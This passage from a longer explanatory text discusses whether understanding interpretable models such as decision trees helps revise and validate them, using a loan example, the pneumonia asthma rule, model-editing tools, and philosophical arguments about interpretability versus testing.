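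The network security cases also lack sound models for comparison, so they cannot show how often a reader would raise a false alarm. Jacobs and colleagues examined seven uses of published models and reported a problem in every one, although they called three of the problems only "potential" or "likely". They warn that a tree with few features can mean either that the model has found a shortcut or that the task is simple. They examined one model, a detector for attacks by Mirai (a program that takes over household devices), because earlier criticism had suggested a fault. Their surrogate tree supported that suspicion by showing that the detector relied mainly on traffic volume. They also stress that finding none of these problems does not make a model trustworthy.

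The pneumonia data offer a rare chance to check what earlier readers may have missed. About 20 years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of its patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model has one curve for each feature, plus joint effects for ten pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern again, but it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier and more intensive care. The original researchers had found the asthma rule and worried about what else their models might have learned, but they had not recognised either of the other two patterns. The rules they read may not have included these patterns, so this doesn't prove that they overlooked them.

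The new model also revealed a gap in the records. Its curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated this range as normal, and the records showed it as zero. A tree might have hidden the gap, because a single split at a heart rate of 125 would look sensible to a doctor.

Other oddities may not be faults. The predicted risk rose slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first rise might be due to retirement, through changes in activity or health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. They propose training the model on other samples to see whether the rise at 86 persists, since the curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

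## Does understanding a tree tell you how to revise it?

In the new town, the loan tree is wrong about 24.5 per cent of applicants. Leaf C receives 40 per cent of all applicants and is wrong about half of those, which accounts for 20 of the 24.5 percentage points. Anyone with these figures can see that leaf C needs work, but the lender could change it in several ways.

### What each repair changes

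| Repair | What it changes | Example in the loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a leaf | The prediction in one region | Leaf C predicts "repays" |
| Update a leaf's probability | The estimated risk in one region | Leaf C's default rate becomes 50 per cent instead of 70 |
| Split a leaf again | One region, which becomes two | Leaf C gets a question about the applicant's employer |
| Move a threshold | The border between regions | The debt limit rises from 0.4 to 0.5 |
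| Drop a feature | Every split that uses it | The lender retrains the tree without debt |
| Impose a constraint | Any part of the tree that breaks it | Higher debt may never lower the predicted risk |
| Choose another near-best tree | Possibly every split | The lender switches to the tree based on job length |

The tree's leaves don't overlap, so relabelling leaf C, updating its probability or splitting it again cannot change the prediction for anyone in leaf A or B. The lender only has to check the people in leaf C.

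Every path passes through the top split, so changing it redraws every region. If the debt limit rises from 0.4 to 0.5, leaf A grows and the other two shrink. Predictions change only for low earners with ratios between the old and new limits, but the lender has to recount the errors in all three leaves. If the lender replaces the debt question with one about job length, the income threshold below it may also need to change, because the learning algorithm fitted it to people with high debts.

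### Repairing the loan tree

Relabelling leaf C would not change the tree's total error. If a leaf receives a share qᵢ of the cases and is wrong about a fraction fᵢ of them, switching its prediction changes the total error by qᵢ(1 − 2fᵢ). For leaf C, this is 0.4 × (1 − 1) = 0. Relabelling leaf A would raise the error by 27 percentage points, and relabelling leaf B would raise it by 24.

Updating leaf C's default rate to 50 per cent doesn't change any prediction either. It would still help a lender that uses the default rates to set interest rates or passes uncertain cases to a loan officer.

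Raising the debt limit could help if most low earners with moderate debts repay. Suppose a quarter of the people in leaf C, or 10 per cent of all applicants, have ratios of at most 0.5, and 70 per cent of them repay. Raising the limit to 0.5 would lower the error rate in this group from 70 to 30 per cent and the total error from 24.5 to 20.5 per cent.

A new split could lower the error more. Suppose half of the people in leaf C work for the local employer that pays bonuses. If 80 per cent of them repay and 80 per cent of the others default, splitting leaf C by employer lowers its error to 20 per cent. The total error is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 12.5 per cent, about half of what it was.

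The lender could not have found this question in the tree, because the loan form doesn't record the employer. The leaf counts showed where to look, but someone who knew the town had to supply the idea, and the lender then needed new loans to test it. With 50 loans on each side of the split, a repayment rate of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 per cent. That is enough to justify the split, though the exact rates would still be uncertain.

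### Repairing the asthma rule

A repair can fail even when everyone agrees on the fault. The models that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia were clearly unsafe for deciding whom to admit. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to correct them. Researchers could remove the asthma feature, retrain without asthmatic patients, or record all asthmatic patients in the training data as having died. In a logistic regression, they could also set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive.

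Removing the asthma feature may only hide the problem. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a model without it could learn part of the same pattern from those. Likewise, if the lender drops debt from the loan records, it can get the tree based on job length. That tree still predicts default for 20 of the 25 people the original tree classed as defaulters, because most low earners with high debts also had new jobs.

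*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore recommends leaving suspicious features in during training and editing their effects afterwards. The unwanted pattern is then more likely to be visible. This works best for additive models. A tree may split on asthma in several places, with different tests below each split, so it has no single asthma effect to remove.

The other repairs have their own problems. Recording asthmatic patients as deaths confuses receiving intensive care with dying, as Caruana and colleagues point out. Setting the weight to zero removes the false reassurance but ignores any extra danger that asthma poses to patients treated at home. The right weight can't be estimated from the records, because hospitals usually gave these patients intensive care. Doctors may be sure the weight should be positive without knowing how large.

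Any of these repairs would probably lower accuracy on other patients from the same hospitals, where the pattern holds. Caruana argues that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, so the original model may suit it well, but a hospital deciding whom to treat needs a repaired one. A fall in test accuracy could therefore mean either that the expert was wrong or that the expert removed a pattern that would have harmed patients.

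### Editing a model by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models. The user selects part of a feature's curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect, or make it rise or fall steadily. To make a curve rise steadily, the program makes the smallest changes that remove every dip, giving more weight to values with more cases. Applied to default rates of 6 per cent among the 100 borrowers with the lowest debts and 4 per cent among the next 300, this method would give both groups the weighted average of 4.5 per cent.

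A physician and three researchers used GAM Changer to edit the pneumonia model. They deleted the asthma effect, which they call a conservative step that may need further adjustment. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. The drop could have been chance, since the data included few patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physician did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so the group set their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

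The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and changed two correct predictions of survival into predictions of death, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Overall accuracy is a weak measure of an edit that affects so few patients, since it would have fallen by at most 0.0056 even if all 28 predictions had become wrong. The 5,000 patients also came from the training data, so this was not an independent test.

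Another model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal, although a physician expected it only to rise. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but it would also have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates. These rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who mostly don't need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore chose a curve that never fell but kept the plateau. Someone who knew only that risk should rise with breathing rate could have chosen either the line or the curve.

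Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Its curve for debt-to-income ratio gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with slightly more. Five of the seven said this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. But they didn't agree on what to do about it:

- one raised the score for people with almost no debt, to keep the relationship simple, and expected other features to account for inexperience;
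- one made the same change because a lender should not punish people for having no debt;
- one was uncomfortable with the change and wanted to consult finance experts;
- one kept the pattern and only smoothed out small bumps.

These data scientists could read the curve and explain it in much the same way. They disagreed about what the model should do, which they could not learn from the curve. Two of the seven also said that at work they had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants. Such an edit can be justified even if it makes predictions slightly worse.

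### Choosing a different tree

A tree's owner can look for a more suitable tree among those that perform almost as well, instead of editing the original. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that displays the trees listed by the method of Xin and colleagues. Users can filter them by accuracy, depth, number of cases in the smallest leaf, and features used.

In one example, TimberTrek displays 1,365 trees that predict rearrest, all scoring within 5 per cent of the best. More than half start with the number of prior crimes, and every tree uses it. Only 33 trees use neither age nor sex. A user who objects to judging defendants by these traits can pick one of the 33 and lose little accuracy on the original data.

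The example is hypothetical, and no study has shown that the program helps people choose better trees. The choice may also achieve less than the user hopes. A tree that doesn't use age can still treat age groups differently, because someone's number of prior crimes depends partly on how long they have lived.

Switching trees has a more basic limit for the lender. One of its near-best trees may happen to do better in the new town, but none of them can use information about the employer.

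### Checking what a revision changed

A revision can change predictions that nobody intended to change. If both versions are small trees, the lender can find every change by comparing overlapping leaves. The new split in the loan tree changes predictions only for low earners with high debts who work for the local employer.

For larger models, *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) proposes a joint surrogate tree, which approximates two models at once. A program grows a single tree from both models' predictions on the same data, choosing splits that fit both sets of predictions. When one more split would reproduce one model's predictions within a group, the tree forks into a separate branch for each model. Below a fork, any two overlapping leaves with different predictions describe a region where the models' predictions seem to differ.

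Haldar and colleagues tested this on 26 pairs of models. They needed about 21 rules on average to describe the differences, compared with 337 when they built a separate surrogate for each model. The shorter lists were almost as precise, but their recall was about 23 per cent lower on average. For one pair of models trained on credit data, the rules covered only 6 per cent of the disagreements. A lender should therefore also run both versions on the same applicants and count the changed predictions to see how much the rules leave out.

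In one of their examples, the comparison revealed that correcting a model's bias had made it worse for some people. An advertising model had predicted too many responses from people who did not own their homes, and someone had applied a method to correct this. The joint tree showed that the corrected model predicted responses from some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34 where the original model had not.

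### Keeping the regions and updating the rest

A lender that updates its tree's leaf probabilities every year but never moves a split can keep using the same printed rules. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a neural network. The method trains a small tree on early data and then freezes it. The network learns to predict which leaf each patient belongs to, and a final layer turns the network's probabilities for the leaves into an outcome prediction. The leaves keep the same meaning as the network and final layer change with new patients.

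They tested the method on intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012, divided into four periods. Each model learned from one period at a time, with some earlier cases mixed in. These are the average AUCs for predicting death in hospital:

| Model | Current period | Earlier periods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

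The advantage over the ordinary tree is large, but the advantage over XGBoost is small and, with only three runs, could be due to chance. In a separate test on diabetes data, Cho and colleagues replaced the frozen tree with a new one at each stage, which redrew the regions. The F1 score, averaged over the three outcome classes, fell from 0.63 to 0.60 on current patients and from 0.59 to 0.49 on earlier ones.

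The stable rules have drawbacks. Across the datasets, the network's most likely leaf matched the patient's actual leaf in 81 to 91 per cent of cases. In the rest, the explanation would include a rule that the patient does not satisfy. The final layer also uses the probabilities of all the leaves, so two patients in the same leaf can get different predictions, and a reader can't work out the prediction from the frozen tree. Cho and colleagues have not tested whether clinicians find the explanations useful, and they acknowledge that a poor initial tree would limit the whole system. If the lender froze the loan tree, no leaf would separate the local employer's staff from the other low earners with high debts.

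### Guided edits against retraining

The refinement of the COVID-19 tree comes closest to a direct test of whether guided edits work better than plain retraining. Chang and colleagues used the first measurements from each of their 944 patients and randomly divided the patients into two halves. They trained a new tree on one half, and it split on LDH and on urea, a sign of kidney function.

They then edited the new tree by hand. They added the lymphocyte split from the original tree, adjusted a threshold, and turned the whole branch with LDH below 481 into a leaf that predicts survival. Medical literature supported the choice of features. The published rates imply these results for the other half, in which 40 of 472 patients died:

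| Model | Errors | Deaths missed | Survivors predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wuhan tree | 74 | 5 | 69 |
| Retrained tree | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Retrained tree, edited by hand | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| Retrained logistic regression | 29 | 23 | 6 |
| Survival predicted for everyone | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The edited tree had the highest accuracy, 94.3 per cent compared with 93.2 per cent for the retrained tree, but the difference is only five patients. Even if the trees disagreed only on those five, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 16. Chang and colleagues report that they simplified the low-LDH branch after seeing that a more detailed version made more errors on the test patients. Because they used the test results to choose the edit, those results probably overstate the edited tree's accuracy.

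Accuracy is also a poor measure of success here. The original tree missed five deaths, while the edited one missed 17. Balanced accuracy was about 86 per cent for the original tree, 78 per cent for the edited one and 74 per cent for the retrained one. If missing a death is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, the original tree was the best of the three. In the training half, the branch with LDH below 481 contained 442 patients. Only 19 of them died, but they made up nearly half of the 39 training deaths. Turning the branch into one leaf gave all 442 patients the same prediction, so the tree could no longer pick out those 19.

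The other studies don't settle the matter. Wang, Kale and colleagues did not compare their edited models with retrained ones. One of their data scientists said that enforcing steady trends and removing small bumps had improved accuracy in use, while another thought retraining the model until it learned the expected patterns was more objective. Cho and colleagues compared automatic updates, none of which depended on a person reading the tree.

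In the loan example, adding the new feature matters more than whether the lender edits the tree or retrains it. Once the lender records each applicant's employer and has enough outcomes, an ordinary learner would probably find the split without help, because the split lowers the impurity in leaf C from 0.5 to 0.32. Without that feature, neither a person nor a learner could make the split. A guided edit has a clearer advantage while outcomes are scarce, because 100 loans may be enough to test one question in one leaf but too few to grow a reliable new tree.

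Retraining cannot fix the asthma rule if the new records come from hospitals that still send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. More such data would only reinforce the model's association between asthma and lower risk. Someone has to change the model by hand or collect different data.

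## Can understanding a model replace testing it?

The asthma rule would have passed a test on other patients from the same hospitals, and the COVID-19 tree was easy to read but still failed abroad. Some researchers argue that nobody should make important decisions with a model that people can't understand, while others argue that good test results are enough.

### The argument from troubleshooting

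Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for interpretable models. It has four premises:

1. In decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment, an undetected fault in a model can do severe harm.
2. Faults in a black box are hard to find and repair.
3. Adding a separate explanation does not solve this, because the explanation is a second model that can have faults of its own.
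4. An interpretable model can usually match a black box's accuracy, at least on tables of data with meaningful features.

Therefore, high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Rudin supports the second premise with the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people get each input wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, about 73 per cent of completed forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With two inputs, as in the loan tree, about 2 per cent will. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they could see it at once in a transparent model.

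COMPAS also illustrates the third premise. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A model that uses race could then approximate COMPAS's scores well without computing them the same way.

For the fourth premise, Rudin draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data, which corrected errors and exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated.

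The fourth premise doesn't always hold. In the 1990s pneumonia project, the neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression, though better interpretable methods have appeared since. Rudin accepts that some applications might need a black box, but says she has not come across such an application.

The argument also assumes, though Rudin does not say so, that people find more faults when they can read a model. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt this for ordinary users, though it is more plausible for experts who are looking for faults. Even if the whole argument is correct, it supports choosing an interpretable model but gives no reason to skip testing. The New York team had to measure performance to know that its changes to the data had helped.

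### The argument from assumptions

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes a more ambitious claim, that people need interpretability to judge reliability at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Infinitely many models fit any set of data equally well but disagree about other cases.
2. Data alone therefore cannot show which model will be right about new cases, so every estimate of future errors rests on assumptions.
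3. People can judge those assumptions only if they can identify and review them.
4. This is feasible for simple models and very hard for complex ones.

Therefore, the less interpretable a model is, the less plausible any judgement of its reliability will be.

The loan records illustrate the first premise. The tree based on debt and the tree based on job length fit the past loans equally well, and nothing in those loans shows which tree will do better in a new town. More testing helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Scorzato points out that scientists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before finding conditions where the laws fail.

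Test scores depend on assumptions too. A score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the data had no influence on the model's design. Scorzato notes that most neural network research has relied on a few popular datasets, so designers may have indirectly adapted their models to the test data by reading earlier papers that used it. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

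Scorzato uses "interpretability" to mean the simplicity of all the assumptions needed to reproduce a model's predictions. A model can be interpretable in this sense even if nobody can follow every step of its computation. For example, physicists can't follow the millions of operations in a computer simulation, but they can examine the few equations that determine its result. The assumptions for a deep neural network may have to include the training data and the starting value of every parameter, because nobody knows which details matter.

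Scorzato places random forests between the two. They are sensitive to some details of training, but they use a limited set of well-defined features, so their owners can state where they apply. The lender could likewise limit the loan tree to applicants with debt ratios of at most 1 and send everyone else to a loan officer. The owner of a network that learns its own features from raw images would struggle to write such a rule.

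On this definition, a printed tree may be only part of a model, because Scorzato counts the conditions for collecting valid data among the assumptions. The printed Wuhan tree leaves out the timing of the blood sample, so by his standard it is incomplete.

One reply is that people can identify an assumption and still be wrong about it. Scorzato accepts that nobody can fully test a model's assumptions, and says that in practice scientists rely on simplicity instead. But in the example, the assumption that each leaf's default rate will be the same in the new town is very simple and still false. The lender can notice and question it more easily because it is simple, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

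Scorzato also limits his claim to cases where no independent check is available. If a model suggests possible drugs and a laboratory tests each one, the tests make the results reliable and the model only saves time. The model's reliability matters when there is no time for a check, as in some safety systems, or when someone needs to know how many cases the model missed, as a lender does when it turns applicants away.

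### The argument from demonstrated performance

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), and Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), deny that people need to understand a model before they can justifiably use it. The core of their position is short:

1. People are justified in relying on a method if they have good evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose.
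2. Tests can provide that evidence even if nobody understands how the method works.

Therefore, understanding is not necessary.

Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and few people would say they should have waited.

The second premise is true only of tests that measure what happens when people use the thing being tested. Drug trials do this, because researchers give the drug to some patients and compare them with others. A test on held-out records measures whether a model's predictions match what happened while nobody was using the model, and the asthma rule would have done well on such a test.

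A trial in which hospitals followed the model's advice could have exposed the fault, so defenders of demonstrated performance can rightly say that a suitable trial would have been enough. But some asthmatic patients in that trial would have gone without the care they needed. The researchers found the same fault by reading a rule, before anyone was at risk, so reading was clearly the better way to find out in this case.

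Trials also cover only the time and place where they happen. A drug's effect depends mostly on human biology, which probably varies less between hospitals than record-keeping and treatment do. Lenders have even less reason to expect stability, since one new employer can change who repays.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position. He argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may prevent the model from working for new patients or lead clinicians to make worse decisions. On this view, whether a hospital needs a readable model depends on evidence about those two effects, and the answer may differ between uses.

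### The names on the variables

In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022), Wentworth argues that readable models are less clear than they look. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rainfall and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The same mathematics could describe someone whose sleep depends on exercise and room temperature, which both depend on the season. Wentworth reasons that:

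1. interpreting a model means knowing what its internal parts correspond to in the world;
2. the names on those parts do not affect the calculations, so they can't guarantee that the parts correspond to anything;
3. without the names, working out what a part corresponds to is the same problem in a readable model as in a neural network.

Therefore, readable models are not more interpretable than neural networks.

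Without names for its inputs and output, the loan tree would predict 1 if x₁ is above 0.4 and x₂ is below 30,000, and 0 otherwise. A reader could still calculate every prediction and prove the same properties, but could no longer judge whether the tree makes sense for borrowers, which is what matters for validation. The surrogate tree for VPN traffic had the same problem because it split on numbered bytes.

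One commenter on the post agrees with the main point but thinks the title is too strong because it ignores model size. If one model has five unnamed parameters and another needs 5,000 for the same task, the first is obviously easier to interpret. If they have a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't interpret either. This argument favours small trees, not trees with hundreds of leaves.

Another reply in the comments is that the features in a dataset usually come with names. This reply is especially strong for decision trees, because each split tests a recorded feature, whereas a neural network calculates many intermediate values that nobody has named. A feature's name can still mislead, as when a failed database link sets incomes to zero, but the lender can investigate how its staff and software produce the figure.

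The most useful exchange is about a handwritten program that finds trees in photographs by looking for green pixels. A commenter argued that the program is interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail on bare winter forests. Wentworth answered that he would call it uninterpretable because it doesn't really detect trees.

They agree about how the program behaves but disagree about what a word means. The commenter's sense is the relevant one for anticipating failures, because a reader can foresee an error precisely when they see that a rule differs from what it is supposed to track. To see that difference, they have to read the rule itself and know that many trees lose their leaves. Wentworth's warning applies to readers who rely only on the label "tree detector".

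### What testing misses and what understanding misses

Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 earns at least 30,000 and has a debt ratio above 1. To be 95 per cent confident that the tree is wrong about fewer than 5 per cent of these people, the lender would need 59 such loans with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In an ordinary test, the lender would have to follow about 59,000 loans to find that many. Someone who reads the tree can see immediately that it predicts "repays" for all these applicants, and can object that people who owe more than they earn are unlikely to keep paying.

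But reading the model gives no estimate of how many of these applicants will default. The objection could be wrong, for example if most of them have large savings. Only outcomes can settle this, but the reader has made the test easier, since the lender can now search other lenders' records for 59 people of this kind.

It is also hard to test a model for conditions that do not exist yet. Nobody can collect outcomes from a future recession, but someone who knows which features the tree uses can think about how a recession would affect those features. Testing on old data misses any fault common to all of that data, such as the shifted headers in the VPN dataset.

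On the other hand, testing can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Researchers who applied the COVID-19 tree to Dutch patients didn't need a theory about blood samples to find that it raised too many false alarms. Someone reading a tree has to ask the right question to find a fault, and that question may concern a factor the tree leaves out, such as self-employment. Reading also can't show how large a known problem is, so it can't settle whether a model with several small faults is still better than the alternative.

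The EU AI Act treats understanding a model and testing it as separate duties. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, so a company that supplies a lender with a scoring model must meet both requirements, and a readable decision tree would not excuse poor accuracy.

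### Predicting what a neural network will do

The loan tree's reader can calculate what it will predict for any applicant, however unusual. Nobody can do this by inspecting a neural network, but researchers have begun to look for internal signs of how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

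- the counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses;
- the nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get perfect results on those strings with either rule. The string ")(" satisfies only one of the rules, because it has one parenthesis of each kind but the closing one comes first.

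All 270 networks classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but a test on those strings could not have predicted how differently the networks would treat 1,000 unfamiliar strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, and 18 apparently went by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

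Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that calculate how much weight a network gives each part of its input. In some networks, a head consistently separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest, even on familiar strings, which suggests that the network keeps track of nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings. However, 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

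A second experiment used 79 networks that turn statements into questions. In training, the auxiliary verb that had to move to the front was always the first one, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary wrongly produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". Here the sign was an early head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary. The published rates imply that 45 of the 59 networks with this head (76 per cent) mostly chose the right auxiliary, compared with 8 of the 20 without it (40 per cent).

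The internal signs were most useful for predictions about networks unlike those already studied. For the parentheses, training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted better than the attention heads, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.85. But when Li and colleagues made predictions for a combination of settings they had left out, the settings alone did little better than chance (0.54), while the heads still gave 0.73.

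To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues also forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though they helped to predict that a network would follow it. In the question task, disabling the heads made almost no difference. A feature of a model can therefore reliably predict the model's behaviour without causing it.

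This method reduces the need to test each network on unfamiliar data, but it does not replace testing. Li and colleagues knew that the heads were a good sign only because they had tested many similar networks on unfamiliar strings. They also used small networks and artificial tasks, and they expect the approach to be harder with larger models and realistic tasks. Even a perfect version would tell the owner of a neural network only which rule the model will apply to an unfamiliar case, which the lender already knows about its tree. It would not show whether that rule is right.

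### Three standards for an interpretation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpreting a model can count as evaluating it, but only if the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a specific test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism on repeated attempts and under somewhat different conditions. It is predictive if it implies what the model will do in cases nobody has examined. Lee and colleagues link falsifiability to repairing known errors, reproducibility to finding bad reasoning behind correct outputs, and predictiveness to anticipating failures.

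They illustrate the difficulty with a translation program that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as "el doctor", which is masculine. If all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, a part of the network that becomes active for these sentences could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would make the program biased. Both readings fit every training sentence, so telling them apart requires other sentences, such as ones about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. The loan records pose a similar problem, since most low earners with high debts also had new jobs.

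Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods for interpreting neural networks against three standards, and find that none meets all three. They judge that attention methods fail every standard, including prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, although those results come from much simpler settings than most uses of neural networks.

They do not rate decision trees. If one applies their standards to the loan tree, the result depends on what the reader claims:

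| Claim | Falsifiable? | Reproducible? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree predicts "repays" for everyone who earns at least 30,000 | Yes, by one counterexample | Yes, any careful reader can confirm it | Yes, for every possible applicant |
| Heavy debt makes low earners default | Yes, with suitable data | Not from the tree, since changing one loan can remove debt from it | Yes, but the tree gives little reason to trust the prediction |
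| More than 30 per cent of people in leaf C will repay in the new town | Yes, once loans come due | Only among readers who know the same things about the town | Yes |

The first claim is about the tree itself, and it meets the standards better than any of the four families of neural network methods. The second claim is about borrowers. Readers often infer the second kind of claim from the first because the same split seems to support both.

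Anticipating failures requires claims like the third. Such a claim has little value as evidence unless the reader states it before seeing the outcomes. The lender could then check it with a small sample. If 25 of the first 50 borrowers from leaf C repay, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 37 to 63 per cent, which is enough to confirm the claim. The researchers who predicted that a detector would miss some Heartbleed attacks tested their claim in much the same way.
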